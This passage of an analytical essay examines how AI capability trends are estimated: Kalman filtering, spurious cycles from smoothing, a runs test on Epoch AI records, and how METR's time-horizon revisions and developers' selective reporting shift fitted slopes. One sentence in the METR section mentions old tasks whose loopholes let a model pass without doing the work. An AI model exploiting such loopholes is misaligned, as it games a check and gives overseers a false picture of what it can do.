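A simplified example leaves out the cycle and fixes the slope at 14.2 points a year, as in Epoch AI's line. Suppose the filter puts the trend at 150.0 on the day of GPT-5's release, with a variance of 1 that grows by 0.02 each day without a new score. When GPT-5 Pro comes out 61 days later, the predicted trend is 152.4 and the variance is 2.22. With a measurement error of 1.8 points, *R* is 3.24 and *K* is 0.41. GPT-5 Pro scores 150.3, which is 2.1 points lower than predicted, so the filter lowers its estimate by 0.8 to 151.5. It then predicts 153.2 for Gemini 3 Pro, which comes out 42 days later and scores 153.1.

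If GPT-5 Pro had come after 16 days, *K* would have been only 0.29, because the filter's prediction would have been less uncertain. The filter can therefore handle uneven release dates. It makes a prediction for every day and corrects it only on days with a score, so the analyst doesn't have to interpolate between scores. If the model includes a cycle, a wait of *d* days advances the cycle's phase by *ωd* and multiplies its amplitude by *ρ* to the power *d*.

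A companion method, the Kalman smoother, revises each of the filter's estimates using later scores. This gives a better history, but only the filter's original estimates show what an analyst could have known at the time.

*Gaussian Process State-Space Modeling and Particle Filtering for Time Series Decomposition* (2025) describes a similar sum of trend, seasonal pattern and noise. It separates them with the Kalman filter and smoother, chooses the size of the shocks by maximum likelihood, and judges the result by AIC. Seasons have a known length, but the length of a cycle in AI scores would have to be estimated from the data. The full model above has six constants (four variances, the damping factor and the angle), and three of them belong to the cycle. By AIC, the cycle is therefore worth including only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 3. Searching for the best period, like searching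 for a break date, would also make the usual thresholds too lenient. Thirteen records are far too few to fit this model and test for a cycle.

Nobody appears to have published a model of benchmark scores that includes a cycle. Krakauer comes closest. He removes linear trends from the scores, ranging from 9 points a year on MMLU to 34 on MATH, but his equation has no term for a cycle.

### How smoothing creates waves

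A simpler approach is to smooth the scores and look for waves, but smoothing can create waves in random data. In *The Summation of Random Causes as the Source of Cyclic Processes*, Slutzky (1937) took the last digits of winning numbers in a Soviet government lottery and replaced each with the sum of ten consecutive digits. Neighbouring sums share nine of their ten digits, so their correlation is 0.9. The correlation falls by 0.1 with each further step and reaches zero for sums ten places apart. The sums rose and fell in waves, and one stretch closely resembled an index of English business cycles from 1855 to 1877.

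*The Meaning of Slutsky* (Mahon and Davies, 2009) describes two ways economists have read Slutsky's result. The waves could be an illusion produced by the arithmetic, or random events with lasting effects could drive real booms and recessions without any regular cause. Both readings could apply to AI. A moving average would turn lucky and unlucky scores into waves, but a chance discovery that helps several generations of models could also produce a real wave.

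A little smoothing would make the 13 distances from Epoch AI's line look like a slow, regular wave on a chart. Unsmoothed, they switch sign seven times. Averaging every three consecutive distances leaves 11 values, of which the first four are positive, the next five negative and the last two positive. These averages go from +0.9 down to −1.1 and back up to +0.8.

#### The Hodrick–Prescott filter

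Many economists separate trend from cycle with the Hodrick–Prescott filter. It picks the trend values *g* that make this sum as small as possible:

$$\sum_t (y_t - g_t)^2 + \lambda \sum_t \left[(g_t - g_{t-1}) - (g_{t-1} - g_{t-2})\right]^2$$

The first part penalises a trend that strays from the data, and the second penalises a trend whose slope keeps changing. If *λ* is zero, the trend matches the data exactly, and if *λ* is very large, the trend is almost a straight line. Economists normally set *λ* to 1,600 for quarterly figures and call whatever remains after subtracting the trend the cycle.

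In *Why You Should Never Use the Hodrick-Prescott Filter*, Hamilton (2016) applies the filter to a random walk. The steps of a random walk follow no pattern, but the filter's "cycle" is highly predictable from its own past. The filter itself creates these patterns, which depend only on its smoothing parameter, *λ*. Hamilton finds the same with real data. Changes in American share prices and in consumer spending are hard to predict from their own past, but after filtering, each series is easy to predict from its own past and from the other.

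His second objection is that the filter uses later data to place the trend in the middle of the series but has none to use at the end. With later data, it treats the 2008 crash as a temporary dip around a flat trend, but with only the data available at the time, it puts much of the fall into the trend itself. Analysts of AI mostly want to know about the latest few months, where this problem is worst.

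Hamilton also shows that the filter is equivalent to an unobserved-components model with a particular trend and a cycle of pure noise. Setting *λ* to the usual 1,600 amounts to assuming that the variance of the cycle is 1,600 times that of the shocks to the trend's slope. He estimated both variances from standard economic series and found them about equal.

Hamilton proposes forecasting a value two years ahead from the four most recent quarterly values and treating the forecast error as the cycle. Moura (2022) objects in a reply, *Why you should never use the Hodrick-Prescott filter*, that this method also creates patterns of its own, requires an arbitrary choice, and yields a trend that lags behind the data. The method cannot yet be applied to reasoning models, because their records cover only seven quarters, too short to check a two-year forecast.

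Pollock, in *Cycles, Syllogisms and Semantics*, argues that the filters econometricians now commonly use cannot create cycles. In one sense this must be right, because a linear filter can only strengthen or weaken waves that the data already contain. But random data contain waves of every length, so a filter that keeps some and removes others will always leave a wave, and that wave gives no reason to expect another one.

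#### Straight lines can do it too

Subtracting a straight line has a similar effect. Diebold (2016) cites a 1981 paper by Nelson and Kang showing that removing a fitted trend line from a random walk leaves false periodicity. For a long random walk, the largest pattern in the residuals is one full wave across the sample, either high at both ends and low in the middle or the reverse. This wave accounts for about 38% of the residuals' variance.

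The first four of Epoch AI's records are on average 0.5 points above the trend line, the next six 0.7 below, and the last three 0.8 above. This could be one turn of a slow cycle, a slight acceleration, or random drift.

### A test on the thirteen records

Epoch AI has not published a test for cycles in these residuals, but its table contains enough to make one. The calculation below is new and is not Epoch AI's. It uses the runs test, which looks only at whether each score is above or below the line. In date order the signs are

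− + − + − − − − + − + + +

A run is an unbroken stretch of the same sign. A slow cycle would keep the scores on one side of the line for a while, so it would produce few runs. With six plus signs and seven minus signs in random order, the expected number is

$$1 + \frac{2 \times 6 \times 7}{13} \approx 7.5$$

The residuals in the series form 8 runs of the same sign. Random shuffling gives 8 or more runs exactly half the time, so the order of the signs is consistent with chance. Four runs or fewer would have been good evidence of slow waves, because chance gives that result only 4% of the time. The correlation between each residual and the next is 0.03, so their sizes show no pattern either.

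The same test on the ten non-reasoning records gives a different result, which is a reason not to rely on the test too heavily. GPT-4 is above the fitted line, the next five records are below it and the last four are above it. That makes three runs, compared with an expected six, and three or fewer would occur by chance only 4% of the time. But the pattern occurred only once, and it reflects GPT-4's long lead and the steep climb that followed. A single straight line fits those records badly, and the runs test can't distinguish a poor fit from a cycle.

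#### What the test would miss

A regular cycle crosses the line twice per period. Over 635 days, a 180-day cycle would cross it about seven times, making about eight runs, the number expected by chance. Only a cycle longer than about 14 months or shorter than about four would give an unusual number of runs. A 14-month cycle would have completed only one and a half periods since September 2024, too few to show that it recurs. The test therefore gives almost no evidence for or against cycles of four to 14 months, which would include a yearly or half-yearly rhythm of new model generations.

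The residuals from the trend line are typically about 1.1 points. If they all came from one regular wave, it would reach about 1.5 points above and below the line, or five or six weeks of progress at the present pace. Epoch AI's intervals imply a measurement error of about 1.8 points for recent record-holders, which is large enough to explain the residuals without any wave.

That limit applies only to the records, though, and a series of records can never fall. Models released in a weak spell don't beat the best earlier score, so they never enter the series, and the spell appears as a long gap between records instead of a low score. In the 104 days between o1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out with scores of 139.7, 141.5 and 141.8, all below o1's 142.7. A better test would include every flagship model and adjust for each company's usual distance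 from the frontier. This would also reduce the upward bias of a series of records.

### Published evidence on timing

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measures how often developers improve their benchmark scores, in order to set a realistic delay between published results in a simulation of the market for benchmarks. It takes scores for eight companies from Epoch AI's archive and, for each company and benchmark, averages the number of months between improvements in the company's own best score. After exclusions, the data covered 20 benchmarks and 93 pairs of company and benchmark.

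The typical wait was between 2.5 and 3.3 months, depending on the skill. Waits were among the shortest for reasoning and safety tests, and among the longest for combined indices and tests of agents that carry out tasks by themselves. The table shows the waits in months for the five companies that have led the field at some point since 2023.

| Company | Benchmarks | Improvements | Average wait | Median wait | Standard deviation |
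|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 17 | 127 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 4.9 |
| Anthropic | 17 | 117 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Google | 17 | 74 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Meta | 9 | 47 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 3.3 |
| xAI | 8 | 23 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 0.6 |

These figures measure release frequency. They cannot show whether gains come in waves, because a company that waits one month and then five has the same average wait as one that waits three months twice. The waits for different skills are also not independent, since one strong model can improve a company's best score on a dozen benchmarks in a day. That would explain why these waits are so similar.

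Some of the regularity also comes from how Dave and colleagues prepared the data. They left out four benchmarks, three of them because new scores arrived much faster than major releases. They also left out every pair with fewer than two improvements, and ended the data for three saturated tests at the last date when anyone advanced the frontier. These choices are sensible for estimating a typical delay, but they remove many of the shortest and longest waits.

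An analyst can easily mistake a rising trend for the effect of model releases. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), a study of programmers at one company, tried to separate the effect of new models on productivity from the effect of growing AI use. As a check, it replaced the dates of three real model releases with an invented one in August 2025. The method found as large an effect for the invented release as for the real ones, so it was picking up a general drift over time. The check isn't perfect, because GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out in the first week of that August, and the programmers may have used them. Likewise, when benchmark scores are already rising, they will be higher after almost any date, so an analyst has to show that they rose more around real releases than around arbitrary days.

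### Do developers swing between coding and reasoning?

Amin makes the most direct claim of an oscillation. He fits a line that predicts a model's GPQA Diamond score from its SWE-bench Verified score:

$$\text{GPQA} = 0.513 \times \text{SWE-bench} + 46.4$$

Models above the line lean towards reasoning, and models below it lean towards coding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 is 13.1 points below the line and Claude Opus 4.6 is 3.5 points above it. Amin interprets this as the latest of several swings in which Anthropic moves towards coding and then recovers within one release.

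The release dates do not fit this explanation. According to Epoch AI, Claude Opus 4.6 came out on 5 February 2026 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 17 February, so the recovery came before the swing it was supposed to correct. The two models also belong to different product lines. Sonnet and Haiku are Anthropic's smaller, cheaper models, and Claude Haiku 4.5 is also 13.0 points below the line. The three Opus models in the data, versions 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, score −0.9, +3.5 and +2.9 points relative to the line, a range of only 4.4 points. Much of the alternation comes from putting large and small models in one sequence.

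Short random series also go up and down often. In a series of independent random numbers, a value with a neighbour on each side is higher than both or lower than both two times out of three. Amin has nine Anthropic models, so seven have neighbours on both sides, and chance would produce about 4.7 peaks or troughs on average. In date order there are four or five, depending on the order of the two Claude 3.5 models.

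The noise is large too. The 95% prediction interval around the line is 16.2 points in each direction, so even Claude Sonnet 4.6 is inside it. Five models released after Amin froze his dataset also fell inside, which is easy when the interval is more than 32 points wide. He found that running GPT-5.4 with more computation moved it by 7.8 points, so a test setting alone can produce half of a swing.

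Amin's other example is DeepSeek, whose models went from +11.2 to +8.0, +2.2 and −4.7. He describes this as a lasting turn towards coding, but the next model he examined, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was back at +2.3. Two tests and a handful of releases are too few to distinguish a lasting change from a cycle or a few noisy scores. Amin accepts that his measure describes what changed but doesn't explain why. The differences between companies look better established than the swings. Google's models have been above the line in every main release he counts, and Anthropic's have on average been below it.

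### Steady progress or large steps

Public scores would rise in steps under either of two accounts of how AI improves. In the first, ability rises steadily inside the companies, and the public sees the accumulated gain only when a model is released. In the second, most of the gain comes at particular moments, when a company finishes a large training run or discovers a new method.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) supports the view that progress is steady. It argues that general ability seldom makes large, sudden jumps, although scores on single tasks sometimes do. One study it cites predicted a model's average error across 17 tasks to within one percentage point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computation. It also warns that a few widely spaced data points can make a smooth change look abrupt. Ho and colleagues calculate that a forecast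 of their index made in September 2024, just as reasoning models arrived, would have only slightly underestimated the pace that followed.

The evidence from training computation does not show whether scores rise smoothly over time. If a company increases its computation tenfold in one go every two years, its scores will jump every two years, even if they rise smoothly with computation.

Research on training methods directly supports the other account. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) measured how much various innovations improved the efficiency of training language models. At the scale of computation common in 2023, replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer accounted for 72% of the gain (on a logarithmic scale). Most of the rest came from a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. The paper describes progress as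 long periods of small refinements separated by rare large transitions. Reasoning models look like another such transition. OpenAI's o1 made the largest step in the table above, and DeepSeek's R1 scored far above V3, the model it was built on.

Changes that come years apart and never reverse are structural breaks, not cycles. The transformer dates from 2017 and the better balance between model size and training data from 2022, a gap longer than the whole history of reasoning models. A cycle would need several successive training runs that each brought a burst of gains, with each burst fading before the next run.

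The public data allow one weak test of whether progress is steady. If it is, longer waits between releases should bring larger steps. Across the 12 steps in the table, the correlation between wait and step size is 0.28, with a 95% interval from about −0.35 to 0.74. That interval includes both zero and the correlation of roughly 0.5 that steady progress with this much noise would give. Without o1's step, the correlation is −0.25.

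The other test uses updates that companies release under an unchanged name. If the steady account is right, these updates should raise scores at roughly the usual pace. OpenAI's GPT-4o gained only 0.6 points over two updates in 191 days, while the best score from any model rose by 7.8 points. DeepSeek-V3 gained 4.0 points in 88 days, faster than the frontier, and DeepSeek-R1 gained 2.3 points in 128 days, slower than the frontier. Most of these gains are within the margin of error. GPT-4o's record fits the account in which most gains come from new methods, but the DeepSeek models do not clearly support either account.

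### What unreleased models could show

Scores for unreleased models would be a much better test. The most useful record would include every version of every model, even the abandoned ones, scored on the same benchmarks at the same settings. It would date each version by the end of its training rather than its public release, and identify which versions started from a new training run and which were refinements of an old model.

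If progress is steady, the best internal score would rise in small steps between releases, and releases would fall at arbitrary points along the way. If large runs and new methods produce the gains, the internal score would stay almost flat for months and jump when a new run ended, perhaps well before the public release. In a cycle, the rate of improvement would rise after each run, fall, and rise again after the next. A score every two weeks for two years would give an analyst about 50 observations, enough to cover four half-year cycles with about 13 scores each.

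METR has seen internal data of this kind at Anthropic, but it was studying the pace of progress and could not publish most of the detail. One company's record would not show whether its rivals follow a similar rhythm. OpenAI's internal scores would be the most useful for explaining the staircase in the public index, because OpenAI set most of the reasoning records. Those scores would need to include the runs that went badly. If a company tests its promising versions more often than its disappointing ones, its internal series will hide weak periods, as the public records do.

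## How later revisions change the estimated trend

Published scores can also be revised. In less than three months, METR estimated the time horizon of the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, at 289, 320 and 293 minutes. Each figure comes from a different vintage, or dated version, of METR's data. A trend line fitted to one vintage can differ from a line fitted to the next.

Economists have long faced this problem with output data. A statistical agency publishes its first estimate of a quarter's output within weeks, revises it as fuller returns arrive, and may revise it again years later when definitions change. Researchers who tested old forecasting methods on the latest figures were using numbers that no forecaster had at the time. *A Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists* (2001), by Dean Croushore and Tom Stark of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, describes a data set built to avoid this.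 For each quarter since late 1965, it records the whole history of output and other series as it stood in that quarter. Each column of the table is a vintage and each row is a period, so reading along a row shows how the figure for one period changed.

Benchmark series change for at least five reasons:

- The testers add tasks or correct faulty ones, so the score measures something slightly different.
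- They move to new testing software, which may get better or worse work out of the same model.
- They change the code that turns passes and failures into an estimate.
- They refit an index with new tests, which can move models that nobody has retested.
- They correct a release date, which moves a point sideways on the chart.

Whether a revision alters the trend depends on which models it affects. If it adds *d* to the score of each model, a least-squares line through the same models changes its slope by

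$$\Delta\,\text{slope} = \frac{\sum (t-\bar t)\,d}{\sum (t-\bar t)^2}$$

where *t* is the release date and *t̄* the average date. If *d* is the same for every model, the sum on top is zero and the slope stays put. For time horizons, *d* is the change in the logarithm, so doubling every horizon would leave the doubling time as it was. The slope changes when early and late models move by different amounts.

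### METR's larger task suite

METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind METR's first horizon estimates took human contractors eight hours or less, and that the best models were running out of tasks they could not do. In January 2026 METR replaced version 1.0 of its estimates with version 1.1, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Some of the old tasks had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, though METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 and estimated the rest.

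METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 models. The table shows the horizons, in minutes, of the seven for which it lists a change.

| Model | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
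| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The old models fell and the new ones rose, which steepens the trend. Two models are enough to show how much. OpenAI released the first GPT-4 and GPT-5 877 days apart, and the doubling time between them is that gap divided by the number of doublings:

$$\frac{877}{\log_2(138/5.4)} = \frac{877}{4.68} \approx 188 \text{ days}, \qquad \frac{877}{\log_2(214/3.5)} = \frac{877}{5.93} \approx 148 \text{ days}$$

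The revision added 1.26 doublings to the distance between the two models. Half of that came from GPT-4's fall and half from GPT-5's rise.

METR's revision shortened the estimated doubling time of time horizons from 165 days to 131, based on all the models in its data released since 2023. This raised the estimated yearly growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold. For models released since 2024, the estimated doubling time fell from 109 days to 89.

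The estimated doubling time since 2023 drops by almost the same proportion when both versions use the same models, so the change is not explained by the slightly different sets of models that METR cautions about. A line through the seven models in the table gives a doubling time of 174 days before the revision and 138 after. (This calculation is not METR's, and not all seven models set records.) Nearly three-quarters of the change in slope comes from the two versions of GPT-4. The estimated pace is therefore faster mostly because the revision lowered the estimate of what AI could do in 2023, and only partly because it raised the estimate for 2025.

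The doubling time since 2019 is 196 days in both versions, but METR did not rerun GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 and kept their old horizons, so three of the points that fix the early end of the trend line could not change. If the new suite had lowered their horizons as it lowered GPT-4's, the long-run doubling time would have been shorter.

METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different distribution of difficulty because it chose them without a rigid rule. It also thinks the new trend describes a slightly different quantity, but it considers the new suite better overall.

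#### Was it the software?

At the same time, METR switched its testing software from Vivaria, which it had built itself, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. To separate the effects of the two changes, it ran five models on the old tasks with both systems.

| Model | Horizon with Vivaria (minutes) | Horizon with Inspect (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 |
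| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 |

In a paired comparison across tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria than with Inspect. METR suspects that Vivaria's scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages each attempt, happened to suit them. Differences of this size can affect the estimated trend. Based on GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.5 alone, the doubling time is 113 days with Vivaria and 102 days with Inspect.

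Most of that gap is probably noise, though. When METR ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 on the new suite, the horizons were 6, 56 and 116 minutes with Vivaria and 5, 57 and 119 with Inspect. The change of software cannot have caused the first GPT-4's fall from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes, because METR ran that model on the new tasks with Vivaria before OpenAI withdrew it.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* calls the faster estimates of AI progress the most relevant news in the January update, but those estimates describe past progress. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, or from 5.4 months to 4.3. That drop is nearly as large as the one, from 5.5 months to 4, that helped bring forward a forecast from the AI Futures Project. A reader comparing the project's earlier and later forecasts needs to know how much of the difference came from new models and how much from new estimates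 of old ones.

### A penalty that flattened the curves

The second revision left every test result as it was. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in the code that fits the logistic curve of success against task length. The code should have chosen the horizon *h* and slope *β* that made a model's results most likely. It was instead maximising

$$C \sum w\,\big[S \ln p + (1-S)\ln(1-p)\big] - \beta^2, \qquad C = 10$$

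where *S* is the share of attempts that succeeded on a task, *p* the share the curve predicts and *w* the task's weight. The first part measures how well the curve fits. The second is a penalty that grows with the slope, a common device known as regularisation, which keeps estimates from becoming extreme when data are scarce. Here it made every curve slightly too shallow. METR's correction raised *C* to 100,000, which leaves the penalty in the code but makes it negligible.

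A curve that is too shallow gives the wrong horizon because the data constrain it only at lengths where there are plenty of tasks. For example, if the results fix a strong model's success rate at 70% on three-hour tasks and a weak model's at 30% on 15-minute tasks, and the penalty lowers both slopes from 0.60 to 0.55, each curve pivots around its fixed point.

| | 50% horizon, slope 0.60 | 50% horizon, slope 0.55 | 80% horizon, slope 0.60 | 80% horizon, slope 0.55 |
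|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model | 12.3 hours | 14.0 hours | 73 minutes | 68 minutes |
| Weak model | 3.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 22 seconds | 16 seconds |

Flattening a curve moves its 50% crossing away from the pivot. This lengthens the 50% horizon of the strong model, whose crossing is to the right of the pivot, and shortens that of the weak model, whose crossing is to the left. The 80% horizons fall for both models. METR found the same pattern in its real estimates. This kind of mistake steepens the trend in 50% horizons because the weak models are the older ones. The correction lowered recent 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed earlier ones less.

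The two 2026 revisions moved some models' estimated horizons in opposite directions. Lee, writing in April, puts GPT-5's horizon at three hours, so we can follow two models through three vintages of the estimates.

| | Version 1.0 | Version 1.1, January 2026 | Version 1.1, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (minutes) | 138 | 214 | about 180 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (minutes) | 289 | 320 | 293 |
| Doubling time between them (days) | 102 | 188 | about 155 |

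GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 came out 109 days apart. The January revision shortened the estimated doubling time between GPT-4 and GPT-5 but lengthened the one between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, because GPT-5 gained more from the new tasks than Claude Opus 4.5 did. Over such a short span, the revised estimate is nearly twice the original, so an apparent slowdown or speed-up based on two or three recent models may be the result of a revision. Old figures also stay in circulation. In August 2026, the FAQ on METR's own page still gave GPT-5 a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, the value from version 1.0.

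#### Choices that could lead to further revisions

Since one mistake could mean there were others, METR reviewed the other choices in its analysis and estimated how much each could change the results for recent models.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 50% horizon | Effect on the 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the suite contains | often a factor of 2 either way | often a factor of 2 either way |
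| Shape of the success curve | up to 35% lower | up to 100% higher |
| Leaving out the published tasks | usually 5 to 10% either way | somewhat lower for many recent models |
| Noise in the human times | about 30% lower (0 to 60%) | about 20% higher (0 to 50%) |
| Capping all tasks at eight hours | 10 to 15% lower | little change |
| Dropping the shortest tasks, or the weighting by task family | less than 10% | less than 10% |

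METR's confidence intervals cover only the first of these. Correcting most of the others lowers the 50% horizons of the best models. The effects of several corrections would therefore probably not cancel out, and a forecaster has some reason to expect the next purely statistical revision to be downward.

METR estimated the effect of noisy human times with a method called SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". Nobody can remove the noise from the recorded times, but an analyst can add more and watch what happens. METR built 200 datasets at each of several levels of extra noise, refitted the horizons, and drew a curve through the results:

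$$\frac{h(\lambda)}{h(0)} = e^{b\lambda}$$

Here *λ* is the amount of added noise, where 1 equals the noise already in the data, and *b* is a fitted constant. Setting *λ* to −1 extrapolates the curve to noise-free data. For Claude Opus 4.6, adding one unit of noise multiplies the horizon by about 1.57, so removing one unit divides the 719-minute horizon by 1.57, giving 458 minutes, or 7 hours 38 minutes.

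The method extrapolates into a region without data, and its results vary a good deal. Adding as much noise as the data already seem to contain left some simulated horizons unchanged and raised others by 150%. Still, the corrected estimates agree more closely than the uncorrected ones. Across four success curves, the estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from about 8 to 12 hours before the correction and from 6 hours 49 minutes to 7 hours 51 minutes after it.

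Such a correction would flatten the recent trend, because METR found that noise had little effect on 50% horizons before Claude Opus 4.5. The doubling time between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were released 182 days apart, would rise from about 90 days to about 135. The doubling time measured from the first GPT-4, released nearly three years before Claude Opus 4.6, would rise by only about a tenth.

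Some errors in the human times affect the trend much less. When ErnestScribbler also accounted for people who tried a task and failed, horizons rose by 28 to 47%, but the doubling time barely changed because most models' horizons rose by similar proportions. Including the uncertainty in the human times widened the models' confidence intervals by 14%.

### Two vintages of the Epoch Capabilities Index

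Each model's score on Epoch AI's index, the ECI, depends on every other score in the table, so scores can change even when there was no coding error. A comparison of two of Epoch AI's datasets shows how much this affects the top-ranked models.

| Model | Data to December 2025 | Data of September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 153.06 | −0.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.03 | 153.31 | +1.28 |

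Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.2 by almost 2 points in the first vintage, but GPT-5.2 leads by a quarter of a point in the second. This 2.2-point change is as large as the average increase from one record score to the next since reasoning models arrived.

At least part of the change must come from new scores for these models or new estimates of how hard the tests are, because the anchors of the scale cannot explain all of it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 130 and GPT-5 is 150 in every vintage by definition, so if new data increase the estimated distance between those two, every model above GPT-5 moves down. A 4% increase would lower Gemini 3 Pro from 153.99 to about 153.07, almost exactly the observed change. But it would also have lowered GPT-5.2 to 151.2, and GPT-5.2 rose. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025, so the first vintage probably contained few independent results for it.

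A swing of 2.2 points is unremarkable given the index's stated uncertainty, since the difference between two recent models has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points if their errors are independent. But it can still change the frontier series. GPT-5.2 fell short of the record under the December scores but beat Gemini 3 Pro under the September scores. Epoch AI counts only one model a day, so its series includes GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 in either case. An analyst who tracked only standard models would have found a new record under the September scores but not under the December scores.

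Changed release dates can matter too. Moving the first version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 9 April 2025 to 31 March changes the slope of the reasoning trend by less than 0.1 points a year. But if it had been dated 16 April, it would not have counted as a record, because OpenAI released the stronger o3 that day.

Epoch AI estimated a slope of 15.5 points a year after the 2024 break, and later 14.2 for reasoning models. The difference does not isolate the effect of revisions, because between the two analyses Epoch AI also added nine months of models and changed how it fitted the lines. One organisation's revisions can also affect another's results. The ECI includes METR's time horizons, so it can change when METR changes its tasks or code.

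### METR's series since May 2026

METR's January suite could measure the best models for only a few months, because Claude Mythos Preview reached the limit of what it can measure reliably. METR added its estimate for that model on 8 May 2026. In August this was still the latest entry in METR's update log, and the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and xAI's Grok 4.3 among recent models without a horizon estimate.

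The November update by Kinniment and colleagues covers abilities relevant to AI research, which are becoming harder to measure, according to its title. Newsroom America reports that it adds more open-ended tasks as well as longer ones. The new suite is therefore both an extension of the series and a new vintage of it.

Attaching new results directly to old ones can distort the trend, as the January change shows. The larger suite raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55%, or 0.63 doublings. At a doubling time of 131 days, comparing that new estimate with the old estimates for earlier models would have added 83 days of apparent progress, although GPT-5 itself had not changed. To join the November results to the earlier series, an analyst needs horizons for some of the same models on both suites.

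News reports can easily confuse different versions of an estimate. METR's original plot, from March 2025, showed task lengths doubling about every seven months from 2019 onwards. Newsroom America writes that it showed a doubling every four months, but that figure matches the trend since 2023 in the January 2026 version.

Longer tasks also make the estimates depend more on the relationship between human completion time and difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty was nearly constant for tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes. They recommend reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, especially as suites grow to include longer tasks. The November update has an appendix on time-horizon diagnostics.

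### Keeping track of revisions

Analysts can deal with much of the revision problem by saving a dated copy of the data each time they fit a trend, as Croushore and Stark did for economic output. METR has published the data for versions 1.0 and 1.1 side by side, so anyone can recalculate the effect of the January change. The copy should include the result of every attempt, along with the version of the tasks, the scaffold and the estimation code. METR could correct its regularisation mistake without rerunning any models because the mistake affected only the fit.

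When a benchmark adds tasks, models have to be run again, and some older ones are no longer available. METR left 19 of its 33 models out of the January update because developers had withdrawn them, they needed a different scaffold, or they had been far from the frontier. Testers can keep more models in the series by running them on the new suite before developers retire them, as METR did with GPT-4 and o1-preview. The oldest models deserve priority because a point at either end of a series affects the slope more than one in the middle.

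When a new estimate of the trend differs from the last one, the analyst can find the reason by making one change at a time. The analyst first re-estimates the trend from the same models, using the old method and the revised scores, then adds the models released since, and finally changes the method. Only the second step shows how the newer models affect the estimated trend.

Analysts should also report revision error separately, because a bootstrap confidence interval leaves out changes in the kind of task, the software and the code. For the seven models in METR's January table, the typical revision was about 0.65 doublings, or a factor of 1.6 up or down. The average was close to zero because decreases for older models offset increases for newer ones. The revisions still added about 0.55 doublings a year to the trend, which changed the doubling time by a fifth. The average alone would have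 hidden this change, so analysts should also report how revisions vary with release date.

METR's 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023, which accounted only for sampling error, was 129 to 211 days. The January estimate of 131 days is just inside it. METR points out that the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, whereas the two suites share most of their tasks, with 102 of the original 170 carried over unchanged. This revision is therefore larger than sampling error should produce. One revision is not enough to predict the size of the next, but METR could gauge it from a series of archived estimates.

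## How selective reporting biases the record

Analysts can detect revisions by comparing two vintages of the data, but they cannot see scores that developers obtained and never published. The record can therefore be too favourable without showing any sign of it. As with revisions, a constant bias raises the level of a trend but not its slope, while a changing bias also alters the slope.

Suppose that a developer's best model really scores 130, 140, 150 and 160 on some index in four successive years.

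| Year | True score | Always 3 points too high | Bias grows by 1 point a year | Only the last score 3 points too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 130 | 133 | 130 | 130 |
| 1 | 140 | 143 | 141 | 140 |
| 2 | 150 | 153 | 152 | 150 |
| 3 | 160 | 163 | 163 | 163 |
| Fitted slope (points per year) | 10 | 10 | 11 | 10.9 |

The growing bias raises the slope by one point a year, and a single score inflated by 3 points at the end of this short series raises it by almost as much. The same error in year 1 would lower the slope slightly, to 9.7.

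### Four practices

Developers choose which benchmark results to publish, and the ones they omit are probably worse on average. If every developer always omits about the same share, the trend is too high but its slope is right. If developers publish a shrinking share, which could easily happen as the number of benchmarks grows, the slope is too steep. In Epoch AI's index, however, the benchmarks that rely on developers' reports are nearly all old, so inflated scores on them would mostly raise the early part of the series and make the trend too flat.

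Developers can also test many versions of a model and publish only the best score. Because scores are noisy, this inflates the published result. The bias grows slowly with the number of versions tested, so it mostly raises the level of a long trend rather than its slope. It can noticeably raise a single score when one developer tests many versions and its rivals test one.

Favourable settings, such as extra computation or a harness written for one model, usually raise individual scores too, rather than the whole trend, because the settings vary from release to release. They make the trend steeper if each generation runs at more expensive settings than the last, as OpenAI's Pro versions did to a small extent.

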